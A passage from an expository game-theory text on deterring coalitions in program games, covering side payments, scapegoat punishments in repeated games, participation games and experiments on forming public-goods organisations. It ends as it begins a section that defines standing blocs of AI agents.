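Suppose the three players' programs use a shared draw to pick one of these outcomes with equal odds, so that each player expects 5/3. If one player deviates, the other two secure their payoffs and leave the deviator with nothing. If two deviate together, one of them could get 3 by joining the outsider instead. For example, if players 1 and 2 make a pact that benefits player 1, player 2 gets less than 3 from it but can get 3 by joining player 3. The outsider's program makes this offer to a member of the pair who submits a program that breaks ranks. No pair's pact is therefore stable, and the three players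 together cannot average more than 5/3 each, so the lottery is coalition-proof.

### When outsiders can afford the reward

Outsiders can break up a pact if they and one member can together get that member more than the pact does, whatever the remaining members do. In the division game, the outsider and the member who leaves control the whole 300.

Tennenholtz's original program sometimes provides such a reward without being designed to. In the three-player game described by Cooper and colleagues, player 2 gets at most 8 from a pact in which players 2 and 3 both change programs, but at least 11 by going back to Tennenholtz's program. No other coalition can make all its members better off, so full cooperation is coalition-proof in this game, although it is not a strong equilibrium.

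In the game with the lawyer, pirates 1 and 2 get 14 pieces of gold each by defecting together. No outcome of the game gives anyone more, so pirate 3's program cannot reward either of them for breaking the pact. The pact therefore holds, and full cooperation is not coalition-proof whatever programs the pirates use.

Outsiders who want to break up a coalition may have to overcome penalties that its members impose on each other. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) studies this problem for a client who hires cloud providers to do a computation. The providers can commit to cheating together by signing a Colluder's contract, a smart contract that holds deposits and enforces the terms. The client responds with a Traitor's contract, which promises immunity and a reward to the first provider who reports the collusion.

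Paying a provider just to stay honest would be less reliable, because providers who knew the offer could write a counter-contract that made collusion profitable again. The client would then have to raise the offer. A provider who reports can instead pretend to collude while secretly betraying the partner. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023), which reuses the contract, specifies a safe order for doing this. The traitor waits for the partner to sign the Colluder's contract, reports the collusion and signs the Traitor's contract, and only then signs the Colluder's contract.

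In a program game, a coalition member cannot break ranks secretly, because the partner's program can read the member's program. This doesn't matter in the division game, because the partner cannot outvote the other two players, and no new pact could pay both its members more than 200 out of a total of 300. But if the members could enforce fines from outside the game, a fine of more than 50 for breaking ranks would hold together a pact that pays them 150 each.

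Rewarding one member of a coalition also means treating its members unequally, and unequal treatment appears to be important in repeated games too. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) finds that punishments that treat everyone alike do not deter coalitions. Scapegoat schemes, which punish players unequally, can deter them if the members' interests differ even slightly.

### Adding actions to the game

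A designer who controls the game can create rewards that the original payoffs do not allow. *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) explains how to construct new actions that make any Nash equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs semi-strong.

In the pirate example, two pirates who defect together would get 150 coins each, but the added Betray action gives each a reason to turn on the other. If both betray, they kill each other and the third pirate gets all 300 coins, so no pact between two pirates is both profitable and stable.

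The general construction is simple if the equilibrium assigns each player one definite action. The designer gives everyone an additional "report" action with the following payoffs:

- If one player reports and somebody else has deviated, the reporter gets more than the highest payoff in the original game. The other deviators get less than the lowest, and players who kept to their assigned actions get their equilibrium payoffs.
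- If one player reports and nobody else has deviated, the reporter gets less than the lowest original payoff.
- If several players report, they and all other deviators get less than the lowest original payoff.

A coalition can benefit all its members only if none of them reports. But then one of them can do even better by reporting the others.

This method fails when players choose at random in equilibrium, because no single action proves that a player has deviated. In one of the paper's examples, each player picks 0 or 1 and gets a payoff of 1 unless the other number is more popular. With three players who all choose at random, each wins with probability ¾. Two players who agree to pick the same number always win, and neither would gain by switching.

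Geffner and Tennenholtz therefore let players bet on each other's actions. Suppose a player is meant to choose an action with probability p but actually chooses it with probability q. A bet on that action gains 1 − p if it is right and loses p if it is wrong, so its expected value is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

Betting on a player who follows the equilibrium gains nothing on average, but betting on an action that a player chooses too often is profitable. If two players in the example agree to always pick 0, each can gain an extra ½ by betting that the other will pick 0. A correct bet imposes a large penalty on its target. No profitable deviation by a coalition is stable, because either some member would gain by placing a bet, or members are already betting on each other and one of them would gain by avoiding the action that attracts those bets.

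Private information makes deviations harder to detect. In another example, three players each receive a private bit, 0 or 1, and the three bits always have an odd sum. Each player then names a bit, and everyone gets 1 if the named bits have an odd sum. If the players name bits at random, they succeed half the time. If they all name their own private bits, they always succeed, yet each player names 0 and 1 equally often, and a player's own bit does not help predict either of the other players' choices individually, so bets on individual players do not reveal the deviation. But each player knows whether the other two bits match, so a bet on both of them together wins with probability ½ instead of ¼.

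The two main theorems cover these two situations:

- If the players' private information is independent, bets on single players are enough. The original equilibrium becomes semi-strong, and no other equilibrium of the enlarged game gives any player more.
- For private information in general, players bet on everyone else's actions together. The original equilibrium again becomes semi-strong, and in no other equilibrium do two or more players get a higher total. One player might still prefer another equilibrium, although Geffner and Tennenholtz conjecture that this cannot happen.

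The second construction can be much larger, because the number of joint actions to bet on grows exponentially with the number of players.

Geffner and Tennenholtz concede that the original equilibrium may not be the only one. In the three-player voting example, player 1 could bet that player 3 will pick 0 while player 2 bets on 1. One of these bets is always right, so player 3 pays the penalty either way. Players 1 and 2 break even on average, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Geffner and Tennenholtz expect players to choose the original equilibrium because nobody does better in any other. They cite experimental evidence and theories of team reasoning, in which people ask what would be best for the group. This argument is weak in their own counterexample, though, because players 1 and 2 get exactly the same payoffs with or without the bets that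 hurt player 3.

They also suggest that the designer could bluff, since nobody would collect the rewards in the intended equilibrium. But a bluff deters only those who believe it. The smallest reward the designer must promise is still an open question.

### Changing only the programs

In the pirate game, programs can protect the equal split without a Betray action. All three pirates submit a program that defects if both other texts differ from its own, and cooperates otherwise. If two pirates switch to programs that always defect, the third pirate's program defects too. When all three defect, the coins are split equally, so each pirate gets 100.

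The pair cannot exploit this reply. If only one of them defects, that pirate and the third get 150 each, and the other member of the pair gets nothing. If both cooperate, everyone gets 100. The pair's total never exceeds 200, so they cannot both get more than 100. A pirate who deviates alone also gets 100, and all three together cannot get more than 300. The programs therefore make the equal split a strong equilibrium, whereas the Betray action makes it only semi-strong.

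This game does not strictly need programs either. If all three pirates defect, they get 100 each, and two who change their actions face the same payoffs as above, so universal defection is already a strong equilibrium. Geffner and Tennenholtz solve the different problem of protecting a particular set of strategies (here, universal cooperation), not just the payoffs it produces.

Their theorem also needs a Nash equilibrium to start from. It could protect universal keeping in the five-player dilemma, but not full contribution, which is not an equilibrium of that game. A designer could instead apply the theorem to the program game, where full contribution is an equilibrium. The theorem allows infinitely many actions, so the programs can serve as the actions.

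Adding new actions to a game can break up a coalition that programs cannot, because the new actions can carry rewards that the original game does not contain. In the game with the lawyer, a reward of 15 pieces of gold for reporting a fellow defector would break the pact between pirates 1 and 2, who get 14 each. But somebody would need the power to take the gold from the other pirates or pay it from elsewhere. Programs do not require this power, because any reward they give a member for leaving the coalition must be a payoff that the game already allows.

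## Allowing for side payments, open and secret

A reward for refusing to join a coalition's deviation works by making one member unwilling to take part. The other members may be able to outbid the reward with a side payment, a transfer of payoff outside the moves of the game.

With side payments, coalition members who gain from a deviation can compensate a member who doesn't. To deter the coalition, outsiders therefore have to hold down its total payoff, whereas without side payments keeping one member from gaining is enough. If a coalition can secure more than its members' current total, it can pay each member their current payoff plus an equal share of the difference. A stable outcome must therefore give every coalition at least its coalitional value, which is not necessary without side payments.

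### What side payments do to free riders

In the five-player dilemma, the outcome with two named keepers is a strong equilibrium only because the three contributors cannot persuade a keeper to join them. With side payments, they can buy a keeper's help. The contributors get 1.2 each and the keeper gets 2.2, a total of 5.8. If all four contribute, they can secure 1.6 each, a total of 6.4. If the three contributors then each pay the former keeper 0.25, they get 1.35 each and the former keeper gets 2.35, so all four gain. The other keeper's program can only go on keeping, and its owner's payoff rises from 2.2 to 2.6.

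The table applies both tests to three outcomes. The figures are calculated from the payoff rule at m = 0.4.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Without side payments | With side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 2.0 each | Stable | Stable |
| One named player keeps | 1.6 for four players, 2.6 for one | Stable | Unstable: all five have 9.0 and could have 10.0 |
| Two named players keep | 1.2 for three players, 2.2 for two | Stable | Unstable: four of them have 5.8 and could have 6.4 |

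Full contribution with equal payoffs passes because no coalition can secure more than 2.0 per member. Full contribution is also the only pattern of contributions that can pass, since any other gives the five players a total below the 10.0 they could share.

Side payments don't guarantee equality, though. If the original agreement can include payments, four players could each contribute and also pay 0.4 to the fifth, leaving them with 1.6 each and the fifth with 3.6. Their combined 6.4 is the most the four can secure without the fifth, and every other coalition also receives at least its value.

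Side payments are less of a threat when they lose value in transfer. In the outcome with two keepers, the three contributors can afford to pay at most 1.2 in total, and a keeper needs to receive more than 0.6 to join them. The deal therefore works only if less than half of the money is lost to fees or other costs.

### Punishing one member

*Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2020) is the most detailed published analysis of open and secret payments. Its players interact in every period and share a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient players. A convention recommends what everyone should do after each possible history. In any period, a coalition can block the recommendation and do something else within its power. Everyone sees which coalition blocked and what it did.

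Let vᵢ(a′) be player i's payoff today if the coalition switches to a′, let Uᵢ′ be the player's average payoff afterwards, and let Uᵢ be what the player would get without the deviation. The coalition blocks if, for every member i,

(1 − δ)vᵢ(a′) + δUᵢ′ > Uᵢ.

A convention is stable if no coalition can gain in this way after any history, including those in which somebody has already deviated. Coalition members can act together today but cannot commit to what they will do later. In Aumann's earlier theorem about strong equilibria of repeated games, by contrast, a coalition can commit to deviating forever.

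One of their examples has three people and a room for two. Alice prefers Bob to Carol, Bob prefers Carol to Alice, and Carol prefers Alice to Bob. Each gets 3 from rooming with their favourite, 2 from rooming with the other person and 1 from being alone. No pairing is stable if they choose only once. If Alice and Bob share the room, for instance, Bob and Carol would both gain by sharing it instead.

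If they choose every month, a convention can have Alice and Bob share the room unless Bob leaves with Carol, in which case it pairs Alice with Carol from the next month on. Bob would get 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, so he stays if 3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2, that is, if δ ≥ ½. Carol would be better off after the deviation, but she cannot carry it out without Bob. The convention protects the new pairing in the same way. If Alice later leaves Carol for Bob, it pairs Bob with Carol and leaves Alice alone.

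Ali and Liu use this idea to prove a folk theorem. If no two players have perfectly aligned payoffs, a stable convention can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax level (calculated without randomisation), as long as the players are patient enough. When a coalition deviates, the convention punishes one designated member, the scapegoat, as if that player had deviated alone. Allowing joint deviations therefore does not shrink the set of payoffs that patient players can sustain.

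A later version of the paper from June 2026, *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, also covers players whose interests are perfectly aligned. Suppose two players each get 1 if they coordinate on one pair of actions and 0 otherwise. No convention can keep their payoffs below 1, because any punishment hurts both equally and both would gain by abandoning it.

### When everyone can see the payments

Side payments make it harder to choose a scapegoat in advance, since the coalition's other members could compensate that player immediately. If everyone can see the payments, the convention can be for players to wait until the members have paid each other and then punish whoever gained least from the deviation. Ali and Liu prove that the folk theorem still holds with open payments, even for players whose payoffs were perfectly aligned, because a payment from one to the other gives them opposed interests.

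The 2026 version illustrates this with a firm that buys 10 units from two suppliers. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm and costs nothing to produce. Either supplier could meet the whole demand, so in a single period the only stable outcome is for the firm to keep all $10. In the repeated game with δ = 2/3, a convention can instead give the firm $4 and each supplier $3 in every period.

Suppose the firm and the first supplier cut out the second and divide the $10 between themselves. The convention's response depends on the firm's share:

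- If the firm takes at least $4, it keeps everything from the next period on. The supplier gets at most $6 once, which is worth 6 × 1/3 = $2 per period on average, less than the original $3.
- If the firm takes less than $4, the convention ignores the deviation. The firm loses money today and gains nothing later.

One of the two therefore has a reason to refuse, however they divide the money.

### Why secret payments undo the punishment

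Now suppose nobody outside the coalition can see how its members divide the $10, and the firm keeps everything in every period after a deviation. The firm can give the supplier the full $10 today, which is worth $3.33 per period on average. The firm gets nothing today but $10 in every later period, which averages $6.67. Both gain from deviating, so the agreement collapses.

Changing the punishment would not help. Ali and Liu prove that if all coalitions can pay secretly, every stable convention gives each coalition at least its coalitional minmax, which is its coalitional value when it can respond to the others' actions. They call this an anti-folk theorem. It holds however patient the players are. The proof has three steps:

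1. Treat the coalition as a single player whose payoff is the members' total. If its total is below the coalitional minmax, this imaginary player could gain by responding optimally in every period.
2. By a standard result about repeated games, a player who can gain from a long series of deviations can also gain by deviating just once, after some history.
3. The members can use secret payments to divide the gain from that single deviation so that each of them benefits. Nobody else sees the payments, so they do not affect what happens later.

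The third step assumes that a payment raises the recipient's payoff by as much as it lowers the payer's. If some of the value were lost in the transfer, the coalition might gain in total and still be unable to make every member better off.

The effect is especially clear in another of their examples, where three players divide a dollar in every period. Player 1 can impose any division with either of the others, but players 2 and 3 cannot impose one without player 1. In a single period, the only stable division is (1, 0, 0), which gives player 1 everything. In the repeated game without side payments, even (0, ½, ½) can last. If player 1 offers player 2 the whole dollar to deviate, the convention switches to (1, 0, 0) from the next period on. Player 2 then averages only 1 − δ, which is no better than the ½ from not deviating if δ is at least ½.

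With secret payments, only (1, 0, 0) remains. Players 1 and 2 can secure the whole dollar, so their payoffs must add up to at least 1, which leaves nothing for player 3. The same argument for players 1 and 3 leaves nothing for player 2. For example, at δ = ½, player 1 could break the equal division between the other two by secretly paying player 2 $1.50 (today's dollar plus 50 cents of player 1's own money). Player 2 would average 75 cents instead of 50, and player 1 would average 25 cents instead of nothing.

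Ali and Liu also consider a game in which players can communicate about secret payments, and so could blow the whistle on them. They obtain the same guarantee for coalitions in a class of equilibria of that game.

Secret payments can even remove every stable convention. If all the players together can choose any outcome, the anti-folk theorem implies that a stable convention must maximize their total payoff after every history, so a punishment cannot lower that total. In a repeated version of the five-player dilemma, everyone would therefore have to contribute even just after somebody had kept. Each player could then get at least 2.6 in every period by always keeping and refusing to pay anyone. Satisfying all five would take at least 13.0 per period, but they have only 10.0 to share, so no convention is stable. (This calculation applies a theorem of Ali and Liu to a game they do not discuss.)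 Unanimity programs avoid the problem in a one-shot game because the outsiders' programs carry out the punishment before anyone can renegotiate it.

### When only some coalitions can pay secretly

Often only certain groups have a private channel for payments. Ali and Liu show that these coalitions are guaranteed their coalitional minmax, while everyone else is guaranteed only their individual minmax. If the players are patient, a stable convention can support any feasible payoffs above those levels.

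A single channel can therefore matter a lot. In the dollar game, suppose only players 1 and 2 can pay each other secretly. Their payoffs must add up to the whole dollar, so player 3 gets nothing, but player 2 can still get a share. If players 1 and 3 can also pay each other secretly, player 2 gets nothing either.

The 2026 version applies the result to wages. If everyone can see past wages, patient firms and workers can sustain almost any division of the gains from efficient hiring. Firms could agree not to poach each other's workers, or workers could refuse to undercut a common wage. If each firm can pay its workers privately, both kinds of agreement fail, and with identical workers, each earns roughly the value that the last worker hired adds. So publishing wages can help either side collude. Workers have more to gain from it when they are plentiful and competition would otherwise push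 their pay towards zero.

### Which payments a program can punish

The following conclusions about one-shot program games are inferences from these results, not published theorems. A program can punish a payment only if it can observe the payment or the code that makes it. Any program that reads a submitted program's text can observe a payment instruction in it, but it can observe a bank transfer between two owners only if it also has access to the bank's records.

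Visibility may still not be enough. In the three-player game described by Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can move 3 units between players 2 and 3 but cannot change their total, which is 16 if both defect and 12 under full cooperation. If player 1's program can predict the actions of players 2 and 3, and they do not toss a coin before submitting their programs, the result depends on the kind of payment they can arrange.

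| Payment between players 2 and 3 | What player 1's program can do | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | Take 3 from either player | One gets 5, the other 11 |
| A fixed amount, visible | Take 3 from the player who pays | The payer gets less than 5 |
| A fixed amount, hidden | Take 3 from either player, without knowing who pays | 8 each, if the other player pays the victim 3 |
| A visible promise to split the total equally | Nothing that changes the result | 8 each |

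A fixed payment that player 1's program can see does not help the pair, because the program can take the payment into account when choosing which of them to punish. A hidden payment does help because the pair can read player 1's program, work out which of them it will punish, and arrange to compensate that player.

The promise to split the total works even when it is public, because the compensation adjusts to whatever player 1 does. Ali and Liu's result for open payments depends on coalition members being unable to make such promises about later periods, so a scapegoat who loses money next year cannot count on the others to make up for it. In a one-shot program game, the whole punishment happens in one round, so a contract or a payment instruction in the programs can cover all of it.

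To withstand binding promises of this kind, a program equilibrium must therefore pass the test on totals, even if every payment is public. Full contribution in the five-player dilemma passes, so unanimity programs do not need to monitor payments. A ring in which each program checks only the next one fails, because a defector can pay the player who should have caught them.

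## What changes if programs can be rewritten after a deviation

Unanimity programs protect full contribution in the five-player dilemma because they all keep if any program's text differs. This threat works only if the players don't replace their programs after a deviation. Suppose one player submits a program that always keeps, and the other four find out while they can still replace theirs. If they do nothing, everyone earns 1.0. If all four switch to programs that contribute when their four texts match, they earn 1.6 each and the deviator earns 2.6.

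If the four relent, all five players gain, including the one they were supposed to punish. A player who expects them to relent will leave, since leaving then yields 2.6 and staying yields 2.0.

At least three of the four have to relent together, because a smaller group loses by contributing. Relenting is therefore also a joint deviation, by the players who were meant to carry out the punishment. Their threat is safe if any one of them changes programs alone, but not if three or four change together.

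Two players can also profit by leaving together, because the other three still gain by contributing. If three leave, the remaining two have no reason to contribute. So once the punishers can relent, single players and pairs profit from leaving, just as they would without punishment.

### Why three players stay

Economists study this problem with a participation game. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) traces the game to research on industrial organisation. Each player first decides whether to join a group. The members then choose the actions that maximise their total payoff, while the free riders outside the group each do what is best for themselves. In the environmental version, countries that join an agreement cut their emissions, and the others benefit without cutting theirs.

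The table shows what happens at each size in the five-player dilemma, where a group of two still keeps.

| Members | Each member earns | Each free rider earns | Total | A member who leaves earns | A free rider who joins earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10.0 | 2.6 | – |

A group is stable if no member gains by leaving and no free rider gains by joining. Groups of five and four are unstable because a member can raise their payoff by leaving, from 2.0 to 2.6 in a group of five and from 1.6 to 2.2 in a group of four. Only a group of three is stable. A member who leaves it ends all contributions and drops from 1.2 to 1.0, and a free rider who joins it drops from 2.2 to 1.6.

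This depends on how players break ties. When nobody else has joined, a player who joins changes nothing, so an empty group could also last. Karp and Sakamoto rule this out by assuming that indifferent players join.

One of their examples becomes exactly the five-player dilemma if we add 2.0 to every payoff. They show that the stable group in that example has 1/m members, rounded up to a whole number, so at m = 0.15 it has seven. The size doesn't depend on the number of players. With 500 players and m = 0.4, only three would contribute. The three would earn 1.2 each, although full contribution would pay everyone 200.

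Cooperation therefore seems to be rarest where each contribution does the most good. Karp and Sakamoto warn against generalizing from this. In another of their examples, each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. The stable size then depends on how steeply the cost rises, not on the damage from emissions. It is three if the cost rises with the square of the cut, but approaches the full group as the cost gets closer to proportional to the cut.

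The players also have to settle who the three members will be. There are ten possible trios, and everyone would earn 1.0 more as a free rider than as a member. If the players cannot coordinate, they might each join at random. In the equilibrium where they all use the same probability, each joins with probability 0.31, at least three join only 18% of the time, and the average payoff is 1.11. (These figures are calculated from the table.)

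In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) used a participation game to challenge the idea that people will reach an efficient outcome if they can enforce voluntary agreements at no cost. They argued that an agreement is only voluntary if people can also refuse to take part in the bargaining. Their model has equilibria that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one. In the five-player dilemma, any cost of joining makes staying out strictly better for a player who expects fewer than two others to join.

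The problem is less severe with two players, because a player who stays out has nobody to free ride on. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that all consistent equilibria of their contracting game are efficient with two players. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all consistent equilibria are inefficient in some situations.

Side payments can enlarge the group only if its three members bind themselves to stay. The three can afford to pay a free rider to join, but any of them could then leave the group of four and earn 2.2.

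### Whether the remaining members would carry on

The argument for a group of three assumes that the other four keep cooperating when one player leaves. In the 1990s, Chander and Tulkens studied the same environmental problem under the opposite assumption, that when a coalition leaves, all the remaining players act separately. Their solution, the gamma-core, contains the outcomes that no coalition can improve on by leaving under that assumption.

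In the five-player dilemma, players who act separately keep rather than contribute, which is also the most harm they can do to the coalition. The gamma-core therefore gives the same result here as the alpha and beta cores, and full contribution with equal payoffs is stable.

The best argument for the gamma-core is that its punishment requires no individual sacrifice. Each remaining player does what is best for them, given that nobody else is cooperating. The agreement was also between all five players, so when one withdraws, the other four may have no agreement among themselves.

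Hoel, Carraro and Siniscalco, and Barrett reached more pessimistic conclusions in the early 1990s by assuming that the remaining members stay together and choose their best joint response. The case for this assumption is that the remaining members can make a new agreement as easily as the old one, and once the departure has happened, each of the four would gain 0.6 by doing so. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, note that refusing a profitable smaller group is weakly dominated, meaning that a player never earns more by refusing and sometimes earns less. They doubt that players who care only about their own earnings could credibly threaten to refuse.

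The delta-core applies this second assumption to coalitions that can share their payoffs. It is empty in the five-player dilemma because any player could earn 2.6 by leaving the other four, and the group's total payoff is too small to give all five that much.

Each assumption fixes the remaining players' reaction in advance. Under farsighted stability, which Ray and Vohra developed for coalitions, players instead choose their moves based on where the process will end. A second player would gain by leaving the group of four, but departures would stop at three because one more would end all contributions. If nobody can rejoin, the first player to leave therefore ends up with 2.2. This is less than the 2.6 they get at first but more than the 2.0 from full contribution, so full contribution is unstable.

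The result changes if the players can come back together. Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, proves that a division of the full group's payoff is farsightedly stable if it meets two conditions:

- Every player gets at least what they would get if everyone acted separately.
- However else the players split into groups, at least one group of two or more earns no more in total than the division gives its members.

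Equal shares of 2.0 meet both conditions in the five-player dilemma. If all players act separately, each earns 1.0. If they split up but one group has three or four members, that group contributes and earns at most 1.6 per member. If no group has more than two members, everyone earns 1.0.

After one player leaves, the others can return to full cooperation as follows:

1. One of the four remaining members leaves, giving up 1.6.
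2. One of the remaining three leaves, giving up 1.2, and contributions stop.
3. The last two separate, and all five players then form the full group again and earn 2.0 each.

Everyone who moves ends up with more than they gave up, and the player who left first gains nothing. But a member who takes the second step must accept 1.0 for a while, expecting full cooperation to return. If the three doubt that it will, they will stay together, and the player who left first will go on earning 2.2.

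Chander's definition requires only that such a path exists, not that the players are sure to follow it. The theorem also covers unequal divisions, such as 1.6 for four players and 3.6 for the fifth, so it does not determine which division the players return to. Whether departures are final therefore matters more in this game than how far ahead the players look. In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* (2007), Ray treats irreversible and reversible agreements separately. He argues that even fully informed players who can make binding agreements at no cost may end up with an inefficient outcome, because some intermediate coalitions can profit from that outcome.

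### Agreements that players can reopen

Karp and Sakamoto offer an explanation of why a smaller group might break up even if no one intends to punish. In their model, players interact in every period and cannot commit for more than one period at a time. Any player can reopen the negotiations, after which a new stable group forms at random. The model has no side payments or sanctions.

The following calculation applies their model to the five-player dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose each negotiation produces the full group with probability p and a random group of three otherwise. The members of a group of three earn 1.2, which is less than a new negotiation is worth, so they reopen talks in the next period. Once the full group forms, everyone earns 2.0 and nobody wants to renegotiate.

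A player might still refuse to join the full group when it first forms. That player earns 2.6 for one period, while the other four earn 1.6. If p is above zero, the four expect more than 1.6 from a new negotiation, so they give up their agreement in the next period. The player who refused must then wait for another success.

If p is above one third, success is likely to return so soon that refusing is worthwhile. If p is zero, a new negotiation is worth 1.6 on average, so the four accept what they have and the fifth player earns 2.6 forever. Full cooperation can last only if players believe that success is possible but no more than one third likely in each negotiation. Karp and Sakamoto call this attitude "sober optimism".

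The threat is more credible here than in models where players break up a group purely to punish a defector, because the four expect to do better by starting again. But it depends on shared beliefs that the payoffs alone don't determine. Karp and Sakamoto see this as one reason real agreements vary so much. Countries concluded 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements, amendments and protocols between 1800 and 2018, and some attracted many members, although pessimistic theories predict that large agreements will fail.

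### What people do in experiments

Kosfeld and colleagues tested whether people accept profitable groups that let others free-ride. In each round, four players received 20 points each and decided whether to volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The organisation formed only if all the volunteers then voted for it. Members shared a cost of 2 points, and everyone else could contribute any amount. The same four people played together for 20 rounds.

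The smallest profitable organisation had three members at a marginal return of 0.4 and two at 0.65. The table shows how often the volunteers approved the organisation.

| Volunteers | Approved at m = 0.4 | Approved at m = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% of 7 cases | 28% of 18 cases |
| 2 | 3% of 34 cases | 38% of 40 cases |
| 3 | 23% of 65 cases | 37% of 59 cases |
| 4 | 69% of 114 cases | 91% of 99 cases |

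When three of the four players volunteered at the lower return, they could have earned about 23.3 points each by forming an organisation, while the fourth would have earned 44. If nobody contributes without an organisation, refusing to form one leaves everyone with 20. The volunteers still refused more than three quarters of the time, so 83% of the organisations that formed at this return included all four players.

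These refusals made free riding a poor choice. At the lower return, a player who stayed out while the other three volunteered would have earned about 25.5 points on average, compared with 28.0 for joining them. (This calculation uses the approval rates in the table and assumes that nobody contributes without an organisation.)

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of earning less than others. In their model, a player who dislikes this enough would rather have no organisation than let somebody else profit from it. Players give up more by refusing when the marginal return is higher, which fits the higher approval rates for groups of three when it is 0.65.

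At the lower return, the option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. At the higher return, they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which was not statistically significant. Many groups ended up with no organisation, especially in early rounds. Refusing to relent therefore made full cooperation more common but sometimes left everyone worse off.

In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, however, Detemple and Kosfeld ran a similar experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve, and organisations almost never formed in the groups of eight or twelve. They had lowered the marginal return as the groups grew, so that an organisation became profitable once half the players joined, whatever the group's size.

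When everyone volunteered, larger groups approved the organisation as readily as small ones, but this almost never happened. When nearly everyone volunteered, most volunteers were willing to go ahead, but a minority strongly objected, and a single objection was enough to block the organisation. The share who objected was no smaller in larger groups. If each volunteer independently had a 20% chance of objecting, for example, three volunteers would all agree 51% of the time, seven 21% and eleven 9%.

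Holdouts in the larger groups were even less likely to change their minds after these repeated failures. The gamma-core's prediction that partial cooperation breaks down was therefore mostly right, but the breakdown did not bring everyone back into the full group.

In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) used ten-player experiments to test whether different rules could attract more members to a coalition. When members had to contribute the amount that maximised their joint payoff, theory predicted a coalition of three, and only a few players joined. Halving the benefits that members had to take into account should have allowed a coalition of six, but it attracted no additional members.

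Under a third rule, each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. More players joined than under the other rules, and the public good increased substantially. Members can respond to a holdout under this rule by proposing very little, and if two do so, no other member can raise the minimum alone. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm report in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014) that voluntary coalitions still achieved less cooperation than a rule that forced everyone to take part.

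Players can also decide in advance how many members an agreement needs before it takes effect. A unanimity program requires all five players. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) show that players who care only about their own payoffs will vote for an efficient requirement, and that the coalition will then form. Players who dislike inequality may demand a larger group or prevent an efficient one from forming, and behaviour in the paper's experiment fits this model.

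### The order in which players commit

A commitment that nobody can revise helps whoever makes it first, but this can help or hurt cooperation. Suppose the five players decide in turn whether to join, and each decision is final. The first two stay out because they know the last three will still gain by joining. The first two earn 2.2 each, and the last three earn 1.2 each. In a working paper on voluntary coalitions, McEvoy describes the same incentive to opt out early and leave the undecided players to bear the cost.

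If four players have already submitted unanimity programs that they cannot replace, the fifth gets 2.0 by joining them and 1.0 by staying out. The threat works because the four players made it before they were tempted to relent.

In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) study whether a mediator who doesn't know the payoffs can use the order of commitments to produce efficient outcomes. In the original game, players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Before it starts, the mediator goes through every point where a player might have to choose and asks that player to commit to a move there. Players may decline, but they cannot take back a commitment.

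In one example, two parties vote in turn on two laws, and each decides whether the law the other wants will pass. Each party gets 3 if both laws pass and 1 if both fail. If only one law passes, the party that wanted it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Without commitments, both laws fail, because the second party will block the first party's law no matter how the first party votes.

Now suppose the second party commits to supporting the first party's law if the first party has supported the second party's. The first party then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by blocking, so it cooperates. The second party gains too, getting 3 instead of 1.

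Arieli and colleagues prove that an order of this kind works for every two-player game in their class. The mediator asks about each decision only after dealing with all the decisions that could follow it. The outcome is always Pareto efficient, meaning no other available outcome is better for both players. Simultaneous commitment would not be enough, because mutual blocking would then also be an equilibrium in the voting example, and every equilibrium would be inefficient in another of their games.

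With four players, there is a game structure for which no order works for all payoffs. One example behind the proof shows how a player may rule out a good outcome to preserve a threat. Player 3 can choose between an outcome that gives everyone 3 and one that gives everyone 1. If player 3 commits to the better one, player 4 commits to a plan under which players 1, 2 and 4 get 4 each and player 3 loses three units.

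Player 3 could threaten to respond with a plan that gives player 1 only 2 and makes players 3 and 4 lose two units each. But player 1 would not accept this plan while an outcome worth 3 was available. Player 3 therefore commits to the outcome worth 1, which makes the threat believable. Player 4 backs down, and everyone ends up with 1 instead of 3.

The three-player case remains open, but Arieli and colleagues have a positive result for any number of players when each player in turn can only end the game or pass the decision on. The five-player dilemma does not have this form because all its players act simultaneously.

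### Making programs costly to replace

The simplest way to prevent relenting is to run the programs as soon as everyone has submitted them. If there must be a delay, each player could pay a deposit that they lose if they replace their program after seeing the others. The deposits below are for the five-player dilemma.

When one player leaves, each of the other four can gain 0.6 by relenting, so a deposit of more than 0.6 deters them. If the player who left can compensate them, the deposit has to be larger. With a deposit of 0.75, each of the four would end up with 0.85 after relenting and would need another 0.15 to match the 1.0 they get by keeping their programs unchanged. Paying all four would reduce the payoff of the player who left by 0.6, from 2.6 to 2.0, which removes the gain from leaving.

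The players cannot hold these deposits themselves, because after a deviation all five would agree to return the money and let the four relent. Someone outside the game has to hold the deposits and refuse to give them back.

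## Applying the checks to blocs of AI agents

So far, any players who could gain together have counted as a possible coalition. Among AI agents, some coalitions exist before anyone submits a program. A bloc is a standing coalition of agents that have the same owner, run the same code (such as copies of one model used by different customers), or have owners who have made an agreement with each other.

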